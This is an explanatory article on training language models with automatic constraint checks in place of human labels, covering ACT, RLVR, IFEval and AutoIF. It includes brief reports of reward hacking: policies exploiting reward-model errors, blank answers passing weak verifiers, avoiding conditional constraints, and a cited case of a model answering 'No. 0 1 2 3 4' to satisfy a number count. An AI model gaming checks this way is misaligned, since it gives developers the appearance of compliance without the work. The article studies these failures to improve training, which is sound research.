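# Aligning language models without human labels by checking sampled responses against constraints

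## Why check constraints instead of collecting human labels

Constraint-based alignment trains a language model on automatic checks of its own responses instead of human ratings. Many requests contain requirements that a program can test, such as staying under 100 words, choosing from a list, or replying in French. The training procedure samples several responses to a request, tests each one, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that passed. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *From Instructions to Constraints*, present this as a general framework called ACT (Aligning to ConsTraints).

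A constraint is a requirement on a response that the request states or implies. A verifier is a program or model that measures how well a response satisfies a constraint, using the request if needed.

### What human labels teach a model, and what they cost

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It generates a response by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and appending it to the text. The text that the user supplies is called the prompt. Because the picking involves chance, one prompt can yield many different responses, and drawing one of them is called sampling. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves a system's behaviour by scoring it, such a distribution is called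 a policy. Training shifts the policy's probability away from some responses and towards others.

A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues documents, so it may not answer a question. For example, it may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. In classic supervised fine-tuning, an annotator reads a prompt and writes a good response, and the model learns to imitate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field. The project used a team of about 40 contractors, and the demonstration set had roughly 13,000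 prompts.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The next stage therefore trains the model on human preferences. An annotator compares several responses to one prompt and says which is better. This judgement is called a preference label, and a preferred response and a rejected one together form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, on a set of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

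OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, on those pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, which is higher the more the annotators would probably like the response. In the last stage, the policy sampled responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to get higher scores. These prompts had no human labels, so this stage relied on the reward model to estimate the annotators' judgement.

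Collecting human labels takes time and money. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and that a good part of the early batches will probably be thrown away. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for prompts from OpenAI's customers, they had to guess what the customer had wanted.

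Constraint checking is one of several ways to use fewer human labels, so it has to compete with cheap judgements from other models as well as expensive ones from people. According to Lambert, responses written by stronger models have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Requirements that many prompts share

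The argument for ACT is that constraint checks can be reused across prompts. Earlier projects labeled each instruction together with the particular text it applied to, so a label for a summary of one article couldn't be reused for a summary of another. Wang and colleagues observed that instructions usually contain constraints, and that these constraints repeat across tasks. For example, "choose from the given options" appears in both information extraction and question answering, and it means the same thing for every sentence and every question. A person has to judge whether a response is good overall, but a few lines of code can check whether it comes from the list, and the same code works for every prompt with a list in it.

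In the InstructGPT project, contractors rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately answered a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the response satisfied a constraint given in the instruction. For a constraint like "two paragraphs or less", a short program could have done the check instead.

Somebody still has to choose the constraints and write or adapt the verifiers, as Wang and colleagues concede in their limitations. But that effort grows with the number of constraint types, while labelling effort grows with the number of responses.

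### One pass through the loop

Wang and colleagues tried the method on tasks including fine-grained entity typing. The model reads a sentence containing a name and chooses which of 112 types apply to the name. The types have two levels of detail, such as the general "person" and the more specific "artist".

Suppose the sentence is "Frida Kahlo finished *The Two Fridas* in 1939" and the name is Frida Kahlo. The prompt holds the sentence, the question and the list of types. It is unlabelled, meaning that nobody has supplied the right answer. The policy samples two responses:

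- person, artist
- person, painter

The verifier splits each response at the commas and checks whether every item is on the list. The first response scores 1 because "person" and "artist" are both on the list, and the second scores 0 because "painter" is not. This score is called the constraint satisfaction rate (CSR). It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the results when several constraints apply. The real verifier for this task also required a specific type to come with its general one ("artist" requires "person"), and a response had to pass both tests to score 1.

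The scores then determine a preference label, with "person, artist" preferred and "person, painter" rejected. This labeled pair has the same form as one from a human annotator, so training methods designed for human preferences can use it unchanged. The update raises the probability of the preferred response and pushes the probability of the rejected one below it, and the loop moves to the next sentence. The verifier cannot label two responses with the same score, so the loop needs samples that differ.

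The verifier rejected a true description of Kahlo, who was a painter, because the user had asked for words from the list. More worryingly, it could also accept a false description. If the policy had sampled "person, athlete" instead of "person, artist", and "athlete" had been on the list, the false answer would have scored 1 and won, because the code doesn't check who Kahlo was. ACT assumes that constraints rule out enough wrong responses to steer the model towards right ones, even though they never identify the right one. The procedure also used some labels here, since each prompt included five solved examples.

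### Where the idea came from

Dan Roth, the last author of the ACT paper, had worked on the same problem 17 years earlier. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) trained a model to mark the fields of a bibliographic citation (author, title, date and so on), starting with only 5 to 300 hand-labelled citations. The model then labelled a pool of 1,000 unlabelled examples, with constraints guiding its choice of labels, and they retrained it on those labels. They ran this cycle five times.

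One of Chang and colleagues' constraints allowed a field to change only at a punctuation mark. A model trained on 30 citations extended the author field of one entry past the name "Lars Ole Andersen" and into the title. Under this constraint, the same model, with unchanged parameters, placed every boundary correctly, and the corrected entry could serve as a new training example. Chang and colleagues also noticed that a few correct labellings broke some of their rules, so they penalized violations instead of forbidding them. Roth (2020) later argued more generally in *Incidental Supervision* that the supervision needed for learning is costly to generate and does not scale.

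In the 2007 method, the constraints help construct the label, and the model learns from the repaired output. ACT leaves the responses unchanged and learns from comparing them, an approach taken from work on human preferences. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) developed *RRHF* as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO in its standard form keeps four models in memory, while RRHF needs one or two. RRHF samples several responses to a prompt, ranks them by score, and trains the model until its own probabilities follow the same order. The scores still came from human preferences, directly or through a reward model. Wang and colleagues kept RRHF's training objective but replaced the human-derived score with the CSR.

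Meanwhile, checkable requirements had become popular for grading finished models. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a model used as a grader may be biased or wrong. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", also have no clear standard. They therefore used only "verifiable instructions", which a simple deterministic program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON. Their benchmark, IFEval, covers 25 kinds of these instructions in 541 prompts and does not include a training method.

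Within about a year, researchers went from testing models with these checks to training models with them. For *Tülu 3*, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled instructions from an existing dataset, added constraints of the kinds used in IFEval, and rewarded the policy when a verification function passed the response. They kept the usual objective for training on human feedback but replaced the reward model with that function. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name still in use. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR specifically to constraints in instructions and called it IF-RLVR. They also used the same verification functions to build preference pairs, which is essentially ACT's procedure.

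Developers can also get such pairs without a verifier. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and once without that requirement. The first poem becomes the preferred response and the second the rejected one. This method relies on the model following the requirement when it is in the prompt, which a verifier would check.

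### How the signal differs from other training signals

Training requires a way to tell better responses from worse ones. Constraint checks are an alternative to three older methods, and the four differ mainly in what people have to supply.

| Signal | What people supply | What a good score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | A judgement on every set of responses | An annotator liked this response better |
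| Learned reward model | A large set of judgements, once | Annotators would probably like this response |
| Reference answer | A correct answer for every prompt | The final answer matches |
| Constraint check | A verifier for every kind of constraint | The response meets this requirement |

Human preferences can cover the widest range of qualities in a response. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to consider truthfulness and possible harm even when the prompt mentioned neither, and constraints taken from the prompt's wording would have missed both. A reward model trained on human preferences covers the same range, but it only estimates what people prefer. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time when tested on annotators whose labels it had not seen. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy in training can drift into exploiting an imperfect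 reward model's errors instead of improving.

A verifier made of ordinary code has no learned parameters to exploit, though it can have bugs and gaps. Other verifiers are trained models, such as one that scores how similar two texts are. These still differ from a reward model because they score one named requirement rather than estimate how much people would like the whole response.

People most easily confuse constraint checks with reference answers, because RLVR covers both. Of the 29,946 prompts in the Tülu 3 training set, exactly half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with constraints. For a grade-school problem, the program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known solution. This nearly settles whether the response is right, but it requires a known solution to every problem. A constraint check needs no solution, so it works with almost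 any prompt once a suitable constraint is attached. However, a great many responses can pass, both good and bad. Passing a constraint check therefore gives the model much less information about what a good response is than matching a known solution does, so the success of RLVR in mathematics is weak evidence about constraints.

More recent work has extended the approach to open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a third option alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judge scores each criterion, and the training run combines the scores into one reward. Each criterion is a constraint, and the judge is a verifier. This makes the method usable on tasks that no short program could check, but the results depend on how good the judge is. The paper also points out that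 being able to verify something does not settle whether to reward it, or by how much, which applies to word counts as much as to rubrics.

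## Which constraints can supply a training signal

Training needs constraints that a program can check reliably and that carry useful information about what the user wanted. Some constraints meet only the first requirement, and others only the second.

### Three classes of constraint

Wang and colleagues write a constraint as a function f and sort constraints into three classes by the function's inputs. They use x for a prompt and y for a response.

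An f(y) constraint concerns the response alone. The entity-typing task has two such constraints, the label list and the hierarchy rule ("artist" requires "person"). The list appears in the prompt, but it is the same for every sentence, so the verifier can store it. Because the check ignores the prompt, a response that passes for one prompt passes for all of them. For example, "person" satisfies both rules for a sentence about Frida Kahlo and for one about the Danube, where it is wrong.

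An f(x, y) constraint compares the response with the prompt. For example, a summary should be relevant to the document it summarizes. A summary that satisfies this constraint for one news article will usually fail it for another, so a stock response will rarely satisfy it. Wang and colleagues scored relevance with a trained similarity model that compared the summary with the article itself, so nobody had to write a reference summary.

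An f({xᵢ, yᵢ}) constraint compares the answers to several prompts. Suppose a passage describes a series of events, and two questions ask what happened before the landslide and what happened after it. No event should appear in both answers. Each answer can look fine alone, so we can only find a contradiction by comparing them. Even then, we can't tell from the contradiction which answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues score whole combinations of answers and give each answer the label of its combination, so a correct answer can be rejected because its partner was wrong.

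### Checkable and informative

Wang and colleagues require that a verifier can check a constraint automatically and that the constraint captures essential knowledge of what the user wants.

The first condition is that the constraint has a working check. *VISA* (Zeng, Tan et al., 2026) describes a system that writes training instructions about images and proposes new types of constraint as it goes. Each proposed type comes with its own verification function, and the system accepts the type only after the function passes a test in an isolated environment.

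The second condition is harder to define. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives definitions that make it precise. The paper is about evaluating personalized responses rather than training, but its definitions apply to both. They start from the set of all responses the user would accept.

- A constraint is **necessary** if every acceptable response satisfies it.
- A set of constraints is **jointly sufficient** if every response that satisfies all of them is acceptable.

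If a constraint is both necessary and sufficient, the responses that pass are exactly the acceptable ones. In practice, most constraints are at best necessary but not sufficient. A response that fails a necessary constraint is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

Suppose 30% of the policy's samples are correct and 60% pass a necessary constraint, meaning one that every correct response passes. Then half of the responses that pass are correct. In general, the share of correct responses among those that pass equals the overall share of correct responses divided by the pass rate. A necessary constraint is therefore most informative when the policy often violates it. For example, "Answer in English" provides no training signal for a model that already answers in English.

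Using only necessary constraints also prevents a wrong response from being preferred to a right one. A right response satisfies every necessary constraint, so its constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is 1 and no wrong response can score higher. If a wrong response also scores 1, the two tie and yield no preference pair. One wrong response can still be preferred to another, which wastes some training but never penalizes a right response.

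An unnecessary constraint removes that protection. Suppose a user asks for whole-food sources of protein, and somebody adds "mention chicken" to two necessary constraints. A good response about lentils now scores 2/3. A response about chicken with invented nutrition figures scores higher, at 1, if no constraint covers the figures.

Li and colleagues look for both kinds of defect by constructing counterexamples. To test whether a constraint is necessary, they have a language model write a response that violates it but satisfies all the others. If a judge model finds that response acceptable, they drop the constraint. To test whether the set is sufficient, they have the model write a response that satisfies every constraint but goes against the user's preferences or the task. If the judge rejects that response, they add a constraint to exclude it.

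On LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, this audit left about three constraints per request. The resulting evaluator rejected 13% of valid responses, half the 26% rejected by an earlier method with 5.4 constraints per request. But it accepted 29% of invalid responses, compared with 25% for the earlier method. The threshold may explain some of these wrong acceptances, since a response needed to satisfy only half of the constraints. The audit also relies on a reference answer for each task, which training without labels doesn't have.

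### How far a label list narrows the answer

A small version of the entity-typing task makes it easy to count the wrong answers that still satisfy necessary constraints. Its list has six types: "person", with the specific types "artist" and "athlete", and "location", with the specific types "city" and "country". The right answer for Frida Kahlo is "person, artist".

Without any constraint, the model can write anything. The list constraint leaves only selections from the six types, and 2⁶ − 1 = 63 of those contain at least one type. The hierarchy rule reduces the 63 to 24. Within the "person" group, an answer can leave out "person" and therefore both specific types, or it can include "person" with any of the four combinations of "artist" and "athlete". The "person" group therefore has five possibilities, as does the "location" group, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 selections, or 24 without the empty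 one.

| Constraints applied | Answers that pass |
|---|---|
| None | Unlimited |
| Label list | 63 |
| Label list and hierarchy | 24 |

The two rules keep the right answer and exclude an unlimited number of wrong ones, but 23 wrong answers still satisfy both rules, including "person, athlete" and "location, city". With the real list of 112 types, the list constraint alone allows about 5 × 10³³ selections.

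The counts overstate the problem because a language model doesn't pick among the 24 at random. For a painter, it is probably already more likely to answer "person" than "location". The training signal depends on how often the wrong answers it actually samples break a rule.

A third rule, that each name may have only one general type, could narrow the set further, to eight answers. But a correct answer may not have to satisfy this rule. If the list also included "organization", the rule would reject a defensible answer for the sentence "France signed the treaty", where France is a place and is also acting as an organization. Tightening a set of constraints often carries this risk of excluding some right answers along with the wrong ones.

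### Constraints that a response can satisfy emptily

Some constraints have trivial solutions. Wang and colleagues trained models on an extractiveness constraint, which requires the model to copy its answer from the input, for example when the task is to find the words in a sentence that name an event. Their check is the Python expression `response in inputx`, which is true whenever the response occurs in the input as a run of characters. The empty string occurs in every string, so a blank response passes. A copy of the whole input also passes, as does "art" if the input contains "started".

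Three further constraints close these gaps: the response must contain at least one word, start and end at word boundaries, and not exceed some length. A ten-word sentence contains 55 runs of consecutive words. A limit of three words reduces these to 27, and usually one of them is right. However, the ban on blank responses may exclude the right response when the sentence contains no event. The developer could ask for and accept the word "none" in such cases, but then "none" would pass for every sentence.

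The no-overlap rule for temporal questions has a similar loophole, because two empty answers share no events and so never conflict. Banning empty answers would close the loophole but also reject some correct answers, which makes the ban an unnecessary constraint in the strict sense. The dataset that Wang and colleagues used contains questions that correctly have no answer. *TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "He ate his breakfast and went out," in which nothing happened before he ate his breakfast. Ning, Wu and colleagues had annotators write such questions so that a model couldn't succeed by always naming the other event.

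A weaker, safer rule requires at least one of the answers about a passage to name an event. The passages in TORQUE contain 7.9 events on average, so this rule would rarely reject a correct set of answers. But a model could satisfy it by listing every event as "after" and none as "before".

Requiring every event to appear in some answer wouldn't work either, because texts often leave the order of events unspecified. In one of Ning and colleagues' passages, snow is disrupting transport while rain is causing floods, and the reader can't tell which began first. Of 200 questions they sampled, 94 involved relations that the standard labels for pairs of time intervals could not directly express.

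Even without empty answers, the no-overlap rule is weak. If a passage has seven events besides the one in the question, each can appear under "before", under "after", under both or under neither, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 possible pairs of answers. The rule forbids only "both", so 3⁷ = 2,187 pairs, or about 13%, pass. A model that swapped "before" and "after" in every answer would pass every time.

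Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint only weakly approximates the right answers. Before applying it, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 labelled examples, which probably made blank answers less common.

A response can also pass a conditional constraint because the condition doesn't apply. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng et al., 2025) collects instructions from 50 real applications in which a language model acts as an agent. One of its examples is "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". A 90-word response meets this requirement without the keyword, and counting it as a success would reward the policy for staying short. *AGENTIF* scores a conditional constraint only when the response or the input triggers it. This removes that reward, but a policy in training could still avoid a difficult constraint by never triggering it.

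Some constraints can be ruled out from the input alone because they don't apply to it. For example, a rule about the relationships between objects doesn't apply to a close-up portrait. Zeng and colleagues have a model inspect each image and discard the types of constraint that don't apply before it writes the instruction.

### Hard and soft constraints

Researchers also sort constraints by the kind of check they need. Simple code can verify a hard constraint, such as a word limit, while checking a soft constraint, such as a style, requires judging meaning. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) treats length, format and keywords as hard and everything else as soft. *RECAST* (2025) divides 19 types of constraint the same way but calls the two groups rule-based and model-based. Hard constraints aren't necessarily more important than soft ones, since a respectful tone may matter more to the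 user than a word limit.

This distinction is independent of the three classes by input, as these examples show:

| What the check takes as input | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Response | At most 100 words | A friendly tone |
| Prompt and response | Every quotation occurs in the article | The summary covers the main points |
| Several prompts and responses | No event both before and after another | Two answers give compatible advice |

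Some constraints need both a language model and code to check them. For example, to verify that an abstract has at least 100 words, Qi and colleagues use a language model to find the abstract and code to count its words.

The best-known collections contain only hard constraints. IFEval's 25 kinds fall into nine groups: keywords, language, length, detectable content (such as a postscript), detectable format (such as JSON), combinations, letter case, fixed openings and endings, and punctuation. Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. One constraint requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. Almost all the constraints in both benchmarks can be checked from the response alone. Checking a few, such as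 repeating the request word for word, also requires the prompt, and none requires comparing the answers to several independent prompts.

Many of these constraints may not teach a model anything essential. A user who asks for JSON usually needs it because a program will read the output, but few users probably need words whose lengths are prime numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem contrived, and that many constraints in real use have no easily verified ground truth.

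The benchmark in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many requests have constraints that code can check. It starts from real requests to a company's in-house assistants. A language model extracts the constraints from each request and writes code to verify them, and a series of tests filters out unreliable verifiers. About 33% of the sampled requests remained after this filtering, and their constraints tended to require JSON with particular fields and value ranges.

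The other dataset, Peng and colleagues' VerInstruct, averages 6.2 constraints per instruction. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports an average of 1.78 code-checkable constraints per prompt in a sample of about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts. Judging by these averages, code can check fewer than a third of the constraints. Of the checkable constraints, 71% required a given phrase, a given number of paragraphs, or given opening words.

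Soft constraints can cover what the response is about. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, point out that the checks in IFEval and IFBench are independent of the main task. Their benchmark asks for a document with a given outline and attaches constraints to particular sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must trace the tournament's origins, contain the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Code verifies how often the word appears, and a judge model verifies the content.

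Attaching a constraint to a section also makes the constraint stricter, since "section 2.1 in French" excludes more responses than "a paragraph in French somewhere". Under this scoring, a response that satisfied every formatting rule but wasn't a meaningful document would get close to zero.

These content constraints bring the set much closer to sufficiency, but they make the checks less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues' judge reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two conditions are hard to meet together because the constraints that code checks almost perfectly tend to carry little information about the answer, while the informative ones need a judge that makes mistakes.

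### Constraints that contradict each other or the task

A prompt with several constraints may have no valid response. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, examined all 231 pairs of 22 checkable instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. Outputting valid JSON was incompatible with nine other instructions, in one case because JSON can't contain markdown headings. A prompt with five of the 22 instructions chosen at random has ten pairs, of which 0.65 are impossible on average.

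When two constraints are incompatible, no response can reach a CSR of 1, and the scoring rule determines which constraint the policy learns to drop. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and returned valid JSON, which made it fail four of the others. If all eight count equally, its CSR is 0.5. A response that ignored the JSON instruction could have satisfied up to seven. Training on the plain average would therefore teach the model to drop the JSON instruction, even if the user's software could read only JSON.

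Developers can screen out many such combinations in advance. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues had a language model flag illogical prompts and then checked the rest by hand. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints and consult it when they combine constraints for training.

Models also fail some pairs that are compatible. In Anand and Chattaraj's tests, about 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs failed significantly more often than the success rates of the separate instructions would predict. When the instructions were to write exactly five bullet points and include a section on assumptions, no response followed both. Such a pair is a legitimate target for training because a response can satisfy both instructions. But until the policy samples one that does, it can learn only from responses that satisfy part of the request.

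A constraint can also conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A usable recipe needs to repeat words such as "the" and "add", so the responses that pass are mostly bad recipes. They also give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. They manually checked the IFBench prompts to avoid cases where a model could fulfil only the request or only the constraint.

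Even when a model can both satisfy a constraint and fulfill the request, it may neglect the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to include exactly five numbers, replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

### Requirements that suit the method badly

Matters of taste fail the first condition. Zhou and colleagues mention the instruction "generate detailed reasoning processes but do not overexplain", and *IFDECORATOR* (2025) includes encouraging ambiguity among its examples of soft constraints. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a response meets such a requirement without either being wrong. A judge model will still return a score, but it will mostly reflect the judge's preferences, so the judge is hard to distinguish from a reward model. Replacing the requirement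 with something countable doesn't help much. A program can count the jokes in a speech that is meant to be funny, but a speech can be funny without jokes, so the count isn't a necessary constraint.

An original response must not copy existing text, and code can check this constraint. But the check covers only the texts that the developer has collected, and random words pass it easily. Comparing a model's responses with one another measures their variety rather than their originality. In practice, developers tend to use a judge to assess originality. The judge prompt that Pyatkin and colleagues used for response quality includes "original and engaging" as one of five criteria for a single score from 1 to 10.

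Truth is hard to check when the prompt contains no source. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, lists faithfulness and factuality as separate kinds of constraint. Faithfulness means agreement with a given text, so a verifier can compare the response with the text in the prompt. Factuality means agreement with the world, which a verifier can't check from the prompt and response alone.

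Asking several related questions catches some errors, because two contradictory answers can't both be true, but a model whose false answers agree with each other still passes. To catch those errors, the verifier needs outside knowledge. This can come from a database, a judge model's memory, or a reference answer for each question, but reference answers are the kind of labels the method was supposed to avoid.

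## Checking constraints with rules and code

A rule-based verifier is ordinary code, such as a word counter or a lookup in a list. It takes very little compute to run and always returns the same result for the same response. The hard part is writing code that tests exactly what the instruction requires.

### A label checker and a rule engine

Wang and colleagues print the code of their entity-typing verifier, which passes the comma-separated answers to two functions. The label-option function returns 0 if any answer isn't on the list of types. The label-hierarchy function uses a table that gives the general type for each specific type, and returns 0 if the response includes a specific type without its general type. A function that finds no violation returns 1, and the final score is the lower of the two results.

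Suppose the policy's two samples for Frida Kahlo are "person, artist" and "artist". Both words of the first response are on the list, so label option returns 1. Label hierarchy skips "person", which isn't a specific type, then looks up "artist", finds "person" among the answers and also returns 1, so the response scores 1. In the second response, "artist" is on the list but "person" is missing, so label hierarchy returns 0 and the response scores 0.

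The verifier needs both functions. Label hierarchy skips any word that isn't in its table, so it returns 1 for "person, painter", and only label option rejects it. The verifier takes the lower of the two results, so the score is either 0 or 1. In general, Wang and colleagues define the CSR as an average of the separate scores, weighted by the importance of each constraint. With equal weights, "artist" would score 0.5 instead of 0.

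Both functions compare text exactly. If the list is in lower case, "Person, Artist" scores 0, although a reader would accept it. This is a false negative, where the verifier fails a response that satisfies the constraint. In a false positive, the verifier passes a response that violates the constraint.

For the temporal questions, Wang and colleagues enforced the no-overlap rule with a rule engine, a program that applies stated rules to a set of facts. They describe it only briefly. They sampled two responses to each question and had the engine examine every combination. Suppose the policy gives these answers about a landslide, and the engine counts one conflict for each event that appears on both sides:

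| Answer to "before" | Answer to "after" | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| rain | evacuation | 0 |
| rain | rain, evacuation | 1 |
| rain, evacuation | evacuation | 1 |
| rain, evacuation | rain, evacuation | 2 |

The engine picks the first combination. With k related questions there are 2ᵏ combinations, so a group of three questions (before, during and after) has eight. If every combination contains a conflict, the engine picks the one with the fewest conflicts, so it can still rank answers.

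### Strict and loose scoring

The checkers in IFEval are more general because they take arguments. For example, one prompt requires a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. The benchmark stores "at least" and 400 with the prompt, and the checker tests the response's word count against them. The same function checks every word limit in the benchmark.

Strict scoring runs the checker once, on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this produces false negatives. In their example, the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the last sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match, and the response fails.

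Loose scoring runs the check on eight versions of the response and passes the response if any version passes. The versions come from applying or omitting each of three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (often "Hope it helps.").

A loose score can therefore never be lower than the strict one. Loose scoring raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied from 77% to 79% for GPT-4 and from 43% to 47% for Google's PaLM 2 S. Some of that rise may come from new false positives. For example, if the limit is 100 words, a 120-word response passes once its 30-word last line is removed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

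### AutoIF: a model writes the checks

People can write 25 checkers by hand, but not thousands. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoIF, a system in which a language model writes the instructions, the functions that check whether responses follow them, and the tests for those functions.

The team at Alibaba started with a small set of handwritten seed instructions, each with a single constraint, and had a model rewrite each one 100 times. They told the model to write instructions about format that a Python function could easily evaluate, and to avoid writing style, metaphor and translation.

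For each instruction, the model then wrote a number of checking functions, K, along with test cases. A test case is a sample response with the verdict that a correct function should return. Either the function or the test may be wrong, so AutoIF keeps only those that mostly agree with each other:

- Each function must compile and return the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases.
- Each test case must get its expected verdict from more than half of the functions.
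- Each instruction must keep at least one function and one test case.

Suppose the instruction is "Keep your response under 20 words", and the model writes three functions and four tests. Function A requires fewer than 20 words, B allows up to 20, and C mistakenly counts characters.

| Test response | Expected | A | B | C | Functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 words, 31 characters | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
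| 15 words, 80 characters | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
| 25 words, 140 characters | fail | fail | fail | fail | 3 of 3 |
| 12 words, 65 characters | fail | pass | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
| **Tests that agree** | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

The last test has the wrong expected verdict, and the filter removes it because only C passes it. C passes exactly half of the tests, so the filter removes C too. A and B give different verdicts on a response of exactly 20 words, but the filter keeps both because no test covers that case.

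Now suppose the model usually misreads "under 20" as "20 or fewer". It writes two functions like B and only one like A, and it adds a test in which a response of exactly 20 words should pass. Two of the three functions agree with this test, so it stays. The two mistaken functions also stay, since they agree with both the mistaken test and the correct ones. The correct function stays too, but AutoIF accepts any response that passes more than half of the functions, so it accepts a 20-word response. Checking for agreement therefore removes the model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes most of the time.

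One of the paper's examples contains this error. The instruction asks for a response "under twenty words without sacrificing clarity", but its function accepts a response of exactly 20 words and doesn't test clarity.

AutoIF next filters by back-translation. The model reads each function and writes the instruction that the code seems to enforce. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares this new instruction with the original. It labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and AutoIF discards the pairs labeled as contradictions, about 15% of cases.

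This step can catch code that tests something incompatible with the instruction, but it is much less suited to catching code that tests too little. For example, the instruction might ask for fewer than 20 words while the code accepts up to 20. Any response that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the original instruction entails the weaker one, and the function passes.

Some contradictions between an instruction and its checking function also get through. Another example in the paper asks for five lines that rhyme AABBA. The function compares only the last character of each line, and it requires the first three to match and the last two to match, which is the pattern AAABB. In the accompanying response, the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops, so the poem passes because of its punctuation.

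AutoIF then attaches each surviving instruction to 16 real user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model writes eight responses to each combination, and AutoIF keeps those that pass more than half of the functions. Some combinations make little sense, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words, so the model also scores how well each response answers the query. AutoIF drops responses that score below 8 out of 10. Because this filter relies on a model's judgement, AutoIF isn't purely rule-based.

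People supply only the seed instructions and the prompts for the model, and no one labels the responses. With Qwen2-72B generating the data, 123,000 raw examples yielded 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and 4,000 preference pairs.

### What AutoIF achieved

Dong, Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned the smaller models on responses that had passed the checks, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best results mostly came from the online version, in which the policy keeps sampling new responses and the functions score them.

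The table shows the share of individual IFEval constraints satisfied under loose scoring and the average score on FollowBench. FollowBench uses GPT-4 as a grader and includes open-ended constraints that simple code can't check.

| Model trained | Model that wrote the data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 53.4 → 57.9 | 52.3 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 53.4 → 69.4 | 52.3 → 55.7 |
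| Qwen2-72B | itself | 86.9 → 88.0 | 62.9 → 67.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B | 39.7 → 56.0 | 11.6 → 49.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B | itself | 88.8 → 90.4 | 60.9 → 66.5 |

The rise from 11.6 to 49.9 overstates AutoIF's effect. LLaMA3-8B started as a base model that had not learned to hold a conversation, and fine-tuning it on ordinary ShareGPT conversations alone raised its score to 38.1, so AutoIF itself added about 12 points. The two large models trained on data they had written themselves, so their gains can't come from imitating a stronger model. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming held steady or rose slightly. Alibaba also used AutoIF for the released Qwen2-Instruct models, and the experiments used an earlier internal version.

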